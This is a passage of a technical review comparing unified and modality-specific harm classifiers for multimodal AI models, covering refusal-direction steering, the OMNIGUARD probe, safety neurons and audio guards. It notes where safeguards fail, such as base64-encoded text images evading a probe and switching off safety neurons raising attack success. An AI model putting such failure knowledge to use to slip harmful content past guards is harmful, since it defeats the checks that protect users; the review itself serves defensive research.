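In Molmo2 and InternVL, the offset caused false alarms, and centring removed most of them but also some correct refusals. Zou and colleagues found the opposite in older models, where images moved activations towards the safe side. The direction of the shift therefore differs between studies, so it does not necessarily produce misses. Gemma3 is the exception in the table, since centring raised its refusals of unsafe images from 26.4% to 43.3%.

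Many of the generated images in ViSU's successor, ViSUv2, were harmless, so ViSU's labels are probably imperfect too, and captioning some of the images counted here as "missed" may be the right response. The full method also lowered a newer model's score on a general test of images and reasoning, with Qwen3.5-9B falling from 50.8% to 38.2%.

MARS uses no harmful images for training. D'Incà and colleagues compared it with SASA, which trains a safety classifier on a model's activations using multimodal data. With SASA, Gemma3 refused 90.0% of the unsafe images but also 71.1% of the safe ones. Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of the unsafe images with SASA, compared with 78.5% with MARS. Labelled multimodal data therefore did not reliably outperform text data and a correction for the offset, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

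### Correcting drift inside multimodal models

A study from May 2026, *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, tests the causal claim more directly. It uses three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. The researchers estimated a refusal direction r from harmful text requests by subtracting the average activation for those that the model answered from the average for those it refused. They estimated the drift from requests in Omni-SafetyBench, as the average difference between a multimodal version and its text version. They then removed any part of the drift that lay along r, and subtracted a multiple of the remainder, g, from the activations:

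h becomes h − λg

Because g is constructed to be orthogonal to r (w · g = 0 in the terms of the gap view), this step can't raise the refusal score in the layer where it happens. The rate of harmful answers still generally fell as λ increased, so the improvement must arise in later layers, which process the corrected activations differently. This supports the idea that a shift between modalities can interfere with safety, but through a different mechanism from a fixed change in a probe's score.

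Large values of λ also reduced accuracy on general tasks, so the researchers built an adaptive version. It applies a small trial correction, measures how far this moves the request towards refusal, and corrects more strongly if the movement is large. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, before and after the adaptive correction.

| Model | Images | Speech | Video |
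|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 17.1 | 56.6 → 8.9 | 65.6 → 34.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 57.6 → 14.2 | 72.6 → 63.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 → 48.5 | 20.8 → 8.8 | 74.4 → 12.0 |

These effects are large, and accuracy on general tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. But the adaptive version uses a refusal signal to set the size of the correction, so its results don't isolate the gap's effect. The correction's effect also varied between models. On MM-SafetyBench, another benchmark of harmful requests with images, it cut harmful answers from 76.8% to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

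A fall in harmful answers can be misleading, because a model that produces nonsense gives few of them. In one comparison, Zou and colleagues' ShiftDC correction cut harmful answers to spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 56.6% to 1.0%, but it also cut the model's accuracy on a general audio test from 66.0% to 3.2%.

Training data clearly matter as well, at least for the modality they cover. Fine-tuning the same model on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, reduced the rate of harmful answers to image requests from 82.1% to 34.1% but raised the rate for video requests from 65.6% to 72.8%.

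The study's main measure of separation compares harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered. Both groups are harmful, so this measure doesn't test detection. The trial correction comes closer to testing it, because in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B it moved harmful requests towards refusal much more than harmless ones. The size of the movement might therefore serve as a score for a harm classifier, but the study uses it only to set the strength of the correction.

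### The missing experiment

No study cited here removes the gap and then measures whether a harm classifier catches more harm. Sharma and Saxena, Sato and colleagues, and Chowers and colleagues used ordinary image classes, plus some search tasks or questions about images. Grassucci, Alomari, Dhimoïla and their colleagues used ordinary pictures, clips and captions. D'Incà and colleagues used images with harm labels but counted refusals. The drift study used harmful requests and counted harmful answers.

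The missing experiment would take few resources. A tester would train a linear probe on the text embeddings of a model such as CLIP, choose a threshold on text, and freeze both. They would then test the probe on matched harmful and harmless messages in every modality. A first version could use Wang, Li and colleagues' requests, which appear as text in images and as speech, with a model that also accepts audio. A second version would need photographs with equivalent text descriptions, because images of text mostly test whether the encoder can read. With 1,000 harmful items per modality, the standard error on a recall of 69% is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect any useful effect.

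The tester would estimate the gap vector on separate items, subtract it from the images, and run the frozen probe again. In another run, they would delete the gap direction by setting every item's position along it to the average for text. (Setting it to zero would shift the text scores as well, and the old threshold would no longer fit them.)

Three controls would make the result interpretable:

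- Deleting a random direction shows whether any alteration would have had the same effect. This is an easy control to pass. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the probe's weights, so deleting it does almost nothing. Sharma and Saxena also deleted the direction with the second-largest variation, which is a harder control.
- Training a second probe with labelled images added, on unaltered embeddings, shows how much of the problem more data would solve.
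- Choosing a separate threshold for images shows whether gap removal does anything that a new threshold can't.

The rival views predict different results:

| Change | If a constant offset causes the misses | If weak perception or missing data causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the gap vector | Recall and false positives on images return to about the levels for text | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate stays low |
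| Delete a random direction | No change | No change |
| Choose a threshold for images | Same gain as subtracting the gap vector | More recall, but many more false alarms |
| Add labelled images to the training | Little gain beyond a new threshold | AUROC rises if data were missing, but not if the encoder never recorded the harm |

A gap that differs between harmful and harmless content would look like weak perception in the first row. To distinguish the two, the tester could estimate separate gap vectors for harmful and harmless items and subtract each from its own group. This correction would be unusable in practice because it requires knowing which items are harmful. It would also separate the groups artificially, so the tester would need to compare it with the same correction using shuffled labels. If image scores still fell short of text scores after the correction, a shift between averages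 could not be the main cause of the misses, whether or not the shift was the same for both groups.

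## The case for one classifier across all modalities

A single classifier can work across modalities despite a gap between them, as long as harmful content differs from harmless content in much the same way in each modality. Researchers who favour unified classifiers think multimodal models already represent harm this way in at least some layers. On this view, a developer only has to pick the right layer or train on enough modalities.

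### A common direction for harm

For each modality m, let δ_m be the average embedding of harmful items minus the average embedding of harmless ones. A linear probe with weights w scores harmful items higher than harmless ones by w · δ_m on average. If every δ_m points in roughly the same direction, one set of weights can rank items well in all modalities. Using a single threshold also requires scores to be at similar levels across modalities, which depends on w · g, where g is the modality gap vector.

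The refusal vectors of Wang, Li and colleagues are differences of this kind. The vectors for images, speech and video pointed almost the same way as the one for text and were 0.95, 1.01 and 0.85 times as long. Multiplying each of these relative lengths by the vector's cosine similarity to the text vector gives the distance between the groups that a probe aligned with text would measure, as a share of the distance for text. This is 89% for images, 98% for speech and 76% for video. In the first invented example, a drop to 76% would still leave an AUROC of about 98%.

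The same team compared the vectors for four single modalities and three combinations and found that one direction explained about 80% of the variance. Their method, OmniSteer, pushes a model's activations along a shared refusal direction. Across three models, it raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%.

However, the harmful messages used to derive these vectors were all words, whether typed, displayed or spoken. Activations for displayed and spoken words stayed above 0.85 in similarity to those for typed text through most layers. For generated pictures of the same subjects, similarity fell to about 0.6 in later layers. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the image generator changing the meaning. But few real photographs match a sentence exactly either, so a direction shared by harmful words in all three forms may not extend to harmful pictures.

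### What a unified classifier offers

A single classifier is attractive mainly because it could transfer to modalities with little safety data. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) starts from an idea in earlier work on jailbreaks, that pretraining covers more kinds of input than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a spoken request that its safety training never taught it to refuse. A classifier that reads a shared representation could apply what it learned from plentiful English text to that request.

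A unified classifier also receives the whole input. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same name, gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" sent with a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop. Each part is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicide. A classifier that receives only one part lacks the information to detect this joint harm.

A single classifier is also simpler to maintain. The guard model in Zhu and colleagues' paper takes a written policy along with the input and applies that policy to any modality, so an operator has one set of rules and one model to update. The operator can also change the guard without retraining the chatbot.

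*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) claims that adding modalities doesn't make a guard worse at text and images. When judging chatbots' responses, the paper's 7B guard averaged 74.98% in the text tests and 70.58% in the image tests, ahead of Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger general-purpose model. But that comparison doesn't show whether training on video and audio lowered the guard's scores. To test that directly, developers would need to train the same guard with and without video and audio.

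### How the OMNIGUARD probe works

Verma and colleagues' method looks for a layer in which inputs with the same meaning have similar representations, then trains a small classifier on that layer:

1. Collect pairs with the same meaning, such as images with captions or recordings with transcripts.
2. Run both halves of each pair through the model. At every layer, average the activations over all tokens to get one vector per item.
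3. Calculate a Universality Score, or U-Score, for each layer.
4. Choose the layer with the highest score and train a classifier on its vectors, using labelled harmful and harmless examples.

If a_i is the vector for a text and b_i the vector for its counterpart, the score for N pairs is

U = (1/N) Σ_i cos(a_i, b_i) − [1/(N(N − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} cos(a_i, b_j)

The first term is the mean similarity of matched pairs, and the second is the mean similarity of mismatched pairs. For images, the team used 517 examples and Molmo-7B, which also wrote the captions. Layer 22 of 28 scored highest. For audio, they used 636 recordings and LLaMA-Omni 8B, and chose layer 21 of 32.

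The classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. It reuses activations that the main model already computes, so it adds very little delay. On one set of text prompts, it took 0.04 seconds, while the next-fastest guard took 4.85 seconds. The operator needs access to the main model's activations, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models.

A layer can have a high U-Score without its modalities overlapping. Suppose the average similarity in one layer is 0.5 for matched pairs and 0.1 for mismatched pairs, while in another layer it is 0.95 and 0.7. The method selects the first layer because the difference is larger (0.4 against 0.25), even though that layer's modalities lie further apart.

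A constant offset between the modalities cancels out of the U-Score, as it does in the contrastive loss, because it changes the average similarity of matched and mismatched pairs by the same amount. Scaling the shifted vectors back to length 1 reduces the score somewhat, but a layer with a large modality gap can still score highest. The U-Score is therefore weak evidence of whether one threshold will suit every modality.

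Verma and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer matters, but only for text. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, the chosen layer averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 59.1% to 68.3% for three other layers.

### What the probe's results show

The image probe averaged 95.44% accuracy on six sets that pair an image with a typed query. VLMGuard, another small classifier that the team trained on the same data, averaged 88.74%. On images of text in five encodings, the probe averaged 79.76% (79.70% in the paper's table). Its accuracy was at least 98.8% on four of the encodings, including rotated and mirrored text, but only 0.40% on base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

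The base64 result seems to be a case where the underlying model didn't understand the input. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may miss harm when this happens.

These accuracy figures are almost certainly recall. The paper describes every image test set as a collection of attacks and gives no false-positive rate, so a probe that flagged everything would score 100%. Over-flagging is a real possibility because the training data contain 3,024 harmful image–query pairs and only 517 harmless ones. Unless training corrects for it, this imbalance adds log(3,024/517), or about 1.8, to the log-odds of harm for every image. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a re-implementation of the method flagged most blank images.

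The base64 images provide a rough control, because if the model can't decode them, they contain text but no threat it can read. The probe flagged almost none of them, so it doesn't flag every image that contains letters. But the typed instructions may also have differed between encodings, so this result can't replace a test with harmless images.

For audio, Verma and colleagues turned English training examples into synthetic speech and trained another probe on the speech. The table compares its accuracy with that of their text probe on the same test prompts.

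| Test set | Speech probe | Text probe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 95.98% | 92.0% |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.42% | 93.3% |
| Simple Safety Tests | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| SaladBench | 94.21% | 90.2% |
| AdvBench | 98.85% | 90.0% |
| Jigsaw toxic comments | 82.03% | 93.2% |

One guard in the paper flagged almost nothing on translated versions of the same prompts, so its score on each set roughly equals the share of harmless items. It scored close to 0% on the first five sets, which must therefore be almost entirely harmful, and 48.62% on Jigsaw, so about half of that set is harmless.

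The speech probe does better than the text probe on most of the harmful-only sets and much worse on Jigsaw, the mixed one. A greater tendency to flag would produce this pattern. If the speech probe's recall on Jigsaw were 95%, about its average on the other sets, its 82% accuracy would mean it flagged about 31% of the harmless comments. It may instead have missed more of the toxic comments, which differ from the harmful requests in the other sets, and we can't tell which happened from accuracy alone.

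Verma and colleagues trained a separate probe for each modality, using Llama 3.3 70B for text, Molmo-7B for images and LLaMA-Omni 8B for speech. Each probe learned from examples in its own modality and handled only that modality. The results show that the same training method works in several modalities, but not that one classifier can detect harm in all of them.

The paper's closest test of transfer is across languages. The text probe was trained on 37 languages and ciphers and averaged 81.88% on others it had not seen, compared with 84.85% on all 73. An equivalent test for modalities would train one probe on typed requests and apply it unchanged to speech and images. When Zou and colleagues did something similar in two older models, the probes became much less accurate on requests with images.

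### The OmniGuard guard model

OmniGuard is a unified classifier built the other way, by training one model on many modalities. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, which already accepts text, images, audio and video, on more than 210,000 labelled examples. The text datasets they drew on were about ten times as large as the image datasets. Three other models, one for text, one for images and video, and one for audio, were given the correct label for each example and wrote an explanation of it. OmniGuard learned to output a verdict, the categories of harm and an explanation.

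The template for these explanations puts the verdict first. If OmniGuard answers in the same order, an explanation can't change the verdict before it, so any benefit must come from training on explanations. The table shows how much the explanations added to the 7B version's average F1.

| Modality | Before safety training | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
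| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Video | 66.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

Labels account for most of the improvement. The image scores may be inflated, because the paper lists the same number of training and test items for each of its three image datasets, and these could be the same images.

Comparisons of modalities are more informative when the content is matched. Zhu and colleagues turned the test prompts from WildGuardMix, a text dataset, into speech, but their results can't show which modality OmniGuard-7B handles better, because the text and speech tests must have used different labels. The guard had an F1 of 78.6 and an accuracy of 92.4% on the text version, and an F1 of 87.8 and an accuracy of 89.2% on the spoken version. These scores are possible only if 14–22% of the text items were harmful and 39–50% of the spoken ones were. Perhaps one test used labels for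 chatbots' responses and the other used labels for users' requests.

### Leaving out one modality

Zhu and colleagues' transfer test is the most directly relevant to using one classifier for all modalities. They trained four versions of the guard, each without safety examples from a different modality, and tested every version on all four modalities. In the table, "seen" is the average score on a modality for the three versions trained with its safety examples, and "unseen" is the score for the version trained without them.

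| Modality | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | 92.2% | 90.2% |

Leaving out a modality lowered F1 by at most 3.4 points and accuracy by at most 5.1 points. The paper reports that average F1 fell from 81.8 to 79.4, but those averages exclude audio. With audio included, average F1 fell from 77.5 to 75.8, a drop of 1.7 points instead of 2.4.

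If the image benchmarks are the same as in the main results, the guard's F1 on images rose from 56.3 before safety training to 76.8 after training on the other three modalities. Adding images to the training raised it by only another point or two. Removing text from the training made the guard worse at detecting harm in speech, which suggests that it uses some of what it learns from text to judge speech.

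This is good evidence that safety training transfers between modalities, but the test is easier than it looks:

- An "unseen" modality was new only to the safety training. Qwen2.5-Omni had already learned to process it.
- Video consists of images, so the version trained without images still had plenty of visual examples.
- Much of the speech data came from the same source as the text data, so the version trained without audio had seen similar prompts in writing.
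- The paper doesn't separate recall from false positives.

Wang and colleagues found much weaker transfer on lettered videos. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B without video, the resulting guard missed more than half of the harmful videos but hardly any harmful items in the other modalities. Training on video doesn't guarantee success either. OmniGuard-7B, whose training data included tens of thousands of videos, missed even more of the harmful videos, although it caught most of the image versions. So an unfamiliar kind of video was a bigger problem for OmniGuard than a missing modality was in Zhu and colleagues' test.

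### Neurons shared between modalities

If models do handle harm in a common way, some of the same internal parts should be active in every modality. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, searched for such parts in the feed-forward section of each layer, where a neuron is a single unit. They scored each neuron by its average activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the model's later calculations:

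importance = |average activation| × length of the neuron's output vector

In every layer, the researchers took the top 3% of neurons for harmful requests and excluded those that were also in the top 3% for harmless ones. They did this separately for text, text with images and text with audio, then kept only the neurons that appeared in all three resulting sets.

To test whether these shared neurons matter, the team switched them off in two models. The average attack success rate across combinations of text, images and audio rose from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA-1.5. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by about one percentage point. General ability barely changed, so the damage was fairly specific to safety. These averages don't show how much each modality contributed.

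For a set of requests with images, Yu and colleagues also switched off all the safety neurons they had found for text with images, including the unshared ones. In Qwen, this raised attack success by 29.4 points, while switching off only the shared neurons raised it by 22.4. In VITA, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points, respectively. Switching off the shared neurons alone therefore produced 76% of the full effect in Qwen and 95% in VITA.

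The shared neurons also help with a modality that the researchers did not use to select them. Tripling these neurons' activations cut the success rate of attacks that combined text and video from 33.4% to 16.0% in Qwen and from 27.8% to 11.4% in VITA.

When selecting the shared neurons, Yu and colleagues added a typed instruction to the harmful requests only. It stated that the request was harmful and told the model to refuse. Because the wording was the same in every modality, some of the shared neurons may respond to the instruction rather than to harm itself. The switching-off tests show that the shared neurons contribute to refusal, but not that they detect harm in pictures or speech.

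The researchers say they wanted neurons involved in the model's safety response, rather than neurons that merely encode harmful content. A harm classifier needs the information about harmful content. When a chatbot answers a harmful request, its refusal neurons may have been only weakly active, so a classifier that relied on them would tend to miss the same requests.

Even a probe on the same model might need separate thresholds, because a shared neuron can have a different typical activation for images than for text. A separate guard model or a probe on CLIP doesn't have these neurons and would have to learn its own shared features. SafeNexus makes it more plausible that such features exist, but Yu and colleagues did not test a classifier. A useful next step would be to select the shared neurons without the added instruction, train a probe on them using only typed requests, and measure its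 recall and false-positive rate on images and speech.

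## The case for routing inputs to modality-specific checks

A classifier that relies on what harmful text, pictures and speech have in common can miss harm that occurs in only one of them. A mocking tone or the sound of a gunshot, for example, has no exact counterpart in writing. Supporters of routing, which means choosing which checks to run on each input, argue that different modalities need different evidence and decision boundaries.

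Speech gives the clearest example. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) labels 32,561 English audio clips by whether any toxicity lies in the words, the voice or both. Of the 16,232 toxic clips, 6,728 are toxic only in the voice, so a text check would have nothing to detect in 41% of them, even with perfect transcripts. That share isn't an estimate for real conversations, because many of the clips are synthetic and "toxic" here includes sarcasm, which many services would allow. The Mandarin dataset in *ToxicTone* (2025) also treats a sarcastic tone as a source of toxicity separate from aggressive wording.

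### A threshold for each modality

The smallest step toward modality-specific checks is to keep one classifier and give each modality its own threshold. The classifier might flag texts that score above 0.5 and images that score above 0.3. This fixes misses caused by a shift in scores between modalities, but not misses that occur because harmful and harmless images get similar scores. It also doesn't help with categories that the classifier doesn't support for images, such as hate in omni-moderation.

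The design needs a classifier that outputs a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model that takes a question about a safety concern, along with text, an image or both, and returns one continuous score. A developer could set different thresholds for text and images, and might also need different ones for each question, since a score of 0.5 may not mean the same for weapons as for hate. If a guard model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", the developer would need access to the probabilities the model assigns to those words.

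### Conversion to text

Another design converts the input to text and then runs a text classifier on it. Speech recognition transcribes recordings, and character recognition extracts lettering from images and video frames. If someone sends the same threat as typed text, a photo of writing and a voice recording, the classifier receives the same sentence each time. The design should also help with the videos containing lettering that most guards missed in Wang and colleagues' tests, since those guards did much better on typed requests.

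Image classifiers may need a separate check for text inside images. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image guard from Google whose scope excludes harm that depends on the meaning of such text. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a moderation system for children that adds character recognition and a text-reasoning stage to its visual classifier and object detector.

Conversion loses whatever the text doesn't record, including tone of voice, background sounds and most imagery. Even the words may not survive intact. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, built 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn at one of five levels of severity. Models then gave each dialogue a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The researchers measured

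sensitivity = the smallest value of (s₀ − s_i) for i = 1 to 5

where s₀ is the average score of the original safe dialogues and s_i is the average at severity i. Sensitivity here is a drop in the average score, so it doesn't give the share of dialogues that a judge would miss.

Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, had a sensitivity of 0.457 with exact transcripts. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and to 0.288 with transcripts from the base version. Yet Whisper's word error rate on the unsafe turns was only 1.95% for the large version and 5.27% for the base version. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that harm often depends on a few words, so a small error can remove the evidence. But the base version made more than twice as many errors as the large version without a larger drop in sensitivity, so transcription errors may not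 fully explain the drop.

Using the audio was not clearly better than using transcripts alone. Audio Flamingo 3, the most sensitive audio model in the main comparison, scored 0.280 with the recording and an exact transcript, about the same as Llama with Whisper's transcripts. Another table in the paper gives Audio Flamingo 3 only 0.05. But this benchmark favours text, because GPT-4o wrote the harm into the words of each unsafe turn.

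### One specialist per modality

Instead of using one shared classifier for every input, a router can send each input to a classifier trained on one modality. This specialist can separate harmful from harmless inputs better if its training data contain the evidence that the shared classifier fails to use. The router can also cause missed harm if it chooses the wrong classifier.

Ba and colleagues trained such a specialist, ToxiAlert, on top of a speech encoder. One part of it predicts the type of toxicity, and another predicts whether the toxicity comes from the words or the voice. On clips that were toxic only in the voice, it correctly categorised 92% of the sarcastic ones, 98% of the frightening ones and 98% of the sexual ones. However, the team made many clips with a single speech generator and chose character voices likely to sound toxic, so ToxiAlert may partly be recognising those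 voices rather than toxicity.

The training data seem to matter more than the model's design. ToxiAlert correctly classified clips as toxic or non-toxic 86.3% of the time, and DeToxy, an older speech classifier, reached 85.7% after training on the same data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without that training, scored 75.4%.

ToxiAlert's advantage shrank on another dataset, DeToxy-B, whose labels depend only on the words. ToxiAlert caught 81% of the toxic clips and GPT-4o Audio caught 49%, but their balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on toxic and safe clips, imply that they also wrongly flagged about 36% and 10% of the safe clips. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, both models separate toxic from safe clips by about 1.2 standard deviations, and ToxiAlert's higher recall on this dataset comes from a lower threshold for flagging clips.

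A unified classifier can also have the right data. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports an average F1 on text prompts of 83.75% for its 3B guard, which handles all four modalities, and 84.33% for the best text specialist. This 0.6-point difference is a weak argument for separate text checks. *SingGuard* describes a guard that uses one model for text and images and routes inputs by difficulty to faster or slower reasoning.

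### Every check at once

The most separate design runs all the relevant specialists in parallel and flags the input if any one of them does. It can catch harm that only one check detects, without having to choose that check in advance, but the false positives add up. If k independent checks each flag a share f of harmless inputs, together they flag

F = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless inputs and the checks' errors are independent, two checks together flag 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of harmless inputs, and four flag 7.76%. On a million harmless recordings, the first check raises 20,000 false alarms and the second adds 19,600.

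To keep the total at 2%, each check must have a false-positive rate of

f = 1 − 0.98^(1/k)

That requires higher thresholds, which reduce recall. The table shows the recall of a single check at the higher threshold, assuming that scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The average scores of the two groups are 4 standard deviations apart in the strong case and 2 in the weak case.

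| Number of checks | False-positive rate of each | Recall, strong separation | Recall, weak separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 97.4% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 95.3% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 0.50% | 92.3% | 28.3% |

Adding a second check lowers the strong check's recall by about 2 points and the weak check's by more than 10. If only one check can detect a given harm, the system's recall on it is hardly better than the recall in the table. Parallel checks do much better when both can detect the harm and their errors are independent. Two weak checks at 1.01% would then catch 61% of it, compared with 48% for one weak check at 2%.

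Real checks are rarely independent. If two checks each flag 2% of harmless inputs, together they flag 2% when they flag the same inputs and 4% when they never overlap. Setting each to 1% keeps the total at or below 2% in every case. The developer can also split the 2% unequally, giving more to the check that would miss the most additional harmful content at a higher threshold.

### AudioGuard

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a system that runs two checks on each recording. The first, SoundGuard, uses an encoder developed for recognising speakers to score the sound itself for each of many cues, including a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, gunfire, cries of distress and sexual sounds. The second transcribes the recording with Whisper and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a small language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or as one of 15 kinds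 of risk.

The system then combines the scores with rules. Each rule lists some sound cues k and content risks l, and it applies if

s_k ≥ τ_k for every listed sound cue, and c_l ≥ τ_l for every listed content risk

where s and c are the scores from SoundGuard and TextGuard and τ is a threshold. One rule might block sexual content in a child's voice, and another might block gunfire whatever the words are. An operator can change the rules without retraining either model.

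Requiring two cues instead of either one reduces false positives but misses more harm. If two checks are independent and each has a 2% false-positive rate, only 0.04% of harmless inputs will trigger both. But if each check detects its own cue 90% of the time, the rule catches only 81% of the recordings that contain both cues.

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard against five audio models prompted to act as guards. The first three rows of the table come from their benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, which includes harmless clips with alarming sounds or words. The ElevenLabs row covers attacks made with that company's voice generator. An answer counts as correct only if the sound label and the content label are both right, but clips without speech are scored on the sound label alone.

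| Test (accuracy in per cent) | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | Gemma 3n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 83.2 | 35.7 | 28.9 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| No speech | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| ElevenLabs attacks | 89.0 | 73.2 | 40.0 | 36.2 | 10.3 | 42.7 |
| Nemotron-Audio | 91.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 68.6 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.3 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 68.2 | 43.0 | 82.9 |
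| Omni-SafetyBench | 74.3 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| AdvWave | 95.3 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 87.2 | 78.0 | 69.2 |
| Average | 87.1 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| Seconds per clip | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 1.04 | 0.82 |

AudioGuard leads on every row except speed, where it trails Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemma 3n. The times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include the delay of calling a remote service, while AudioGuard ran on a local graphics card. AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 averages 25 points on the three AudioSafetyBench tests but 4 points on the other four tests.

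Most of the lead on speech comes from identifying voices. The models had to label the content and also name the public figure speaking. When only the content label counted, TextGuard was right 93.6% of the time and Gemini 3 93.4%. SoundGuard's developers had trained it to identify speakers, while the other models had only a prompt, and some commercial models may decline to identify people by voice. So the result is good evidence that a specialist can provide information a general model doesn't, but it doesn't show that general models miss harmful words in speech.

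TextGuard sometimes scores below other models on content alone. It scored 84.9% on Omni-SafetyBench, behind Gemma 3n (96.0%) and GPT-Audio (91.6%), and was just behind Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio on Jailbreak-AudioBench. Omni-SafetyBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is the same as recall, and Gemma 3n may have led by flagging more inputs overall, whether harmful or not. The paper doesn't report separate recall and false-positive rates, which could show whether it did.

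Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. AudioGuard's 89.0% on the ElevenLabs attacks is higher than SoundGuard's 79.0% for the sound label alone, which is impossible if both labels must be right. On clips without speech, where only the sound label counts, Gemini 3 scores 74.9% in one table and 57.3% in another. Such errors could account for the small leads on the external benchmarks, but probably not for the large lead on speech.

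Training TextGuard on text that had been converted to speech and then transcribed by a speech recogniser raised its content accuracy on the speech test from 90.2% to 93.6%, so a text check can learn to tolerate some transcription errors. Changing the thresholds had a much larger effect. Average accuracy on AudioSafetyBench was 86.6% with all thresholds at 0.5, but 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

### VoiceSHIELD-Small

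A specialist can also skip the transcript. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, argue that transcribing first causes delay, discards tone and passes recognition errors on to the text check. Their classifier, made by the company Emvo, reads the output of Whisper's encoder directly. The encoder produces a vector e_t for each of T short time steps, and the classifier averages them:

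h = (1/T) Σ_t e_t

A small neural network then turns h into a probability that the speech is malicious. Whisper's decoder can write the transcript at the same time, but the classification doesn't depend on it.

The classifier takes 45–60 milliseconds to reach a verdict on a fast graphics card and 90–120 on a mid-range one. Ranjan and colleagues put a pipeline of Whisper and a text moderator at 250–320 milliseconds. In testing, the classifier missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and flagged 1 of 647 safe ones.

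The test was fairly easy. Voice actors recorded most of the clips in studios, and the safe ones include requests such as setting a timer. The malicious ones try to manipulate a voice assistant, for example by asking for a password, so the words alone would usually reveal them. Four of the seven misses had background noise, and two were phrases shorter than two seconds. Ranjan and colleagues didn't run a transcript pipeline on the same clips, so they show that their method is fast, but not that it misses less than a transcript pipeline would.

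Averaging may explain some misses. Whisper's encoder produces 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of audio, so a one-second sound contributes only about 3% of their average, h. Ranjan and colleagues consider this an advantage because malicious intent usually runs through a whole utterance, but it would make a gunshot or a brief threat in a long recording harder to detect.

Skipping the transcript may not avoid recognition errors either. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares speech models with pipelines that transcribe first, on ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories. The speech models often made the same mistakes as pipelines built on the same language model. On a sentiment test, 66% of the shared errors involved a faulty transcript, which suggests the speech models had misrecognized the same words. VoiceSHIELD-Small has no language model behind its encoder, so it may behave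 differently.

In the paper's tests, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the false-positive rate from 0.15% to 0 but increased the share of malicious clips missed from 2.3% to 5.6%. These figures don't quite match the main results, which give 2.3% for a threshold of 0.2, so the smaller differences between thresholds mean little.

### Setting and maintaining the thresholds

Any of these designs needs thresholds that developers have measured for each modality. A workable procedure is:

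1. Collect harmful and harmless items in every modality and keep them out of training. The harmless set should reflect ordinary use and also include difficult cases, such as news footage of violence.
2. Choose a target false-positive rate for a whole message, and divide it among the checks that can run on that message.
3. Score the harmless items, and set each threshold so that only the target share scores above it.
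4. Measure recall on the harmful items at that threshold, using items that played no part in choosing it.

If recall is still low for one modality, the developer needs better training data or another check.

The harmless sets have to be large. With 1,000 harmless items and a target of 2%, the true false-positive rate could easily be between about 1.1% and 2.9%. With 3,000 items, the range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.5%. Halving the target, as two parallel checks require, roughly doubles the number of items needed for the same relative precision. VoiceSHIELD-Small's single false positive in 647 clips is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.9%.

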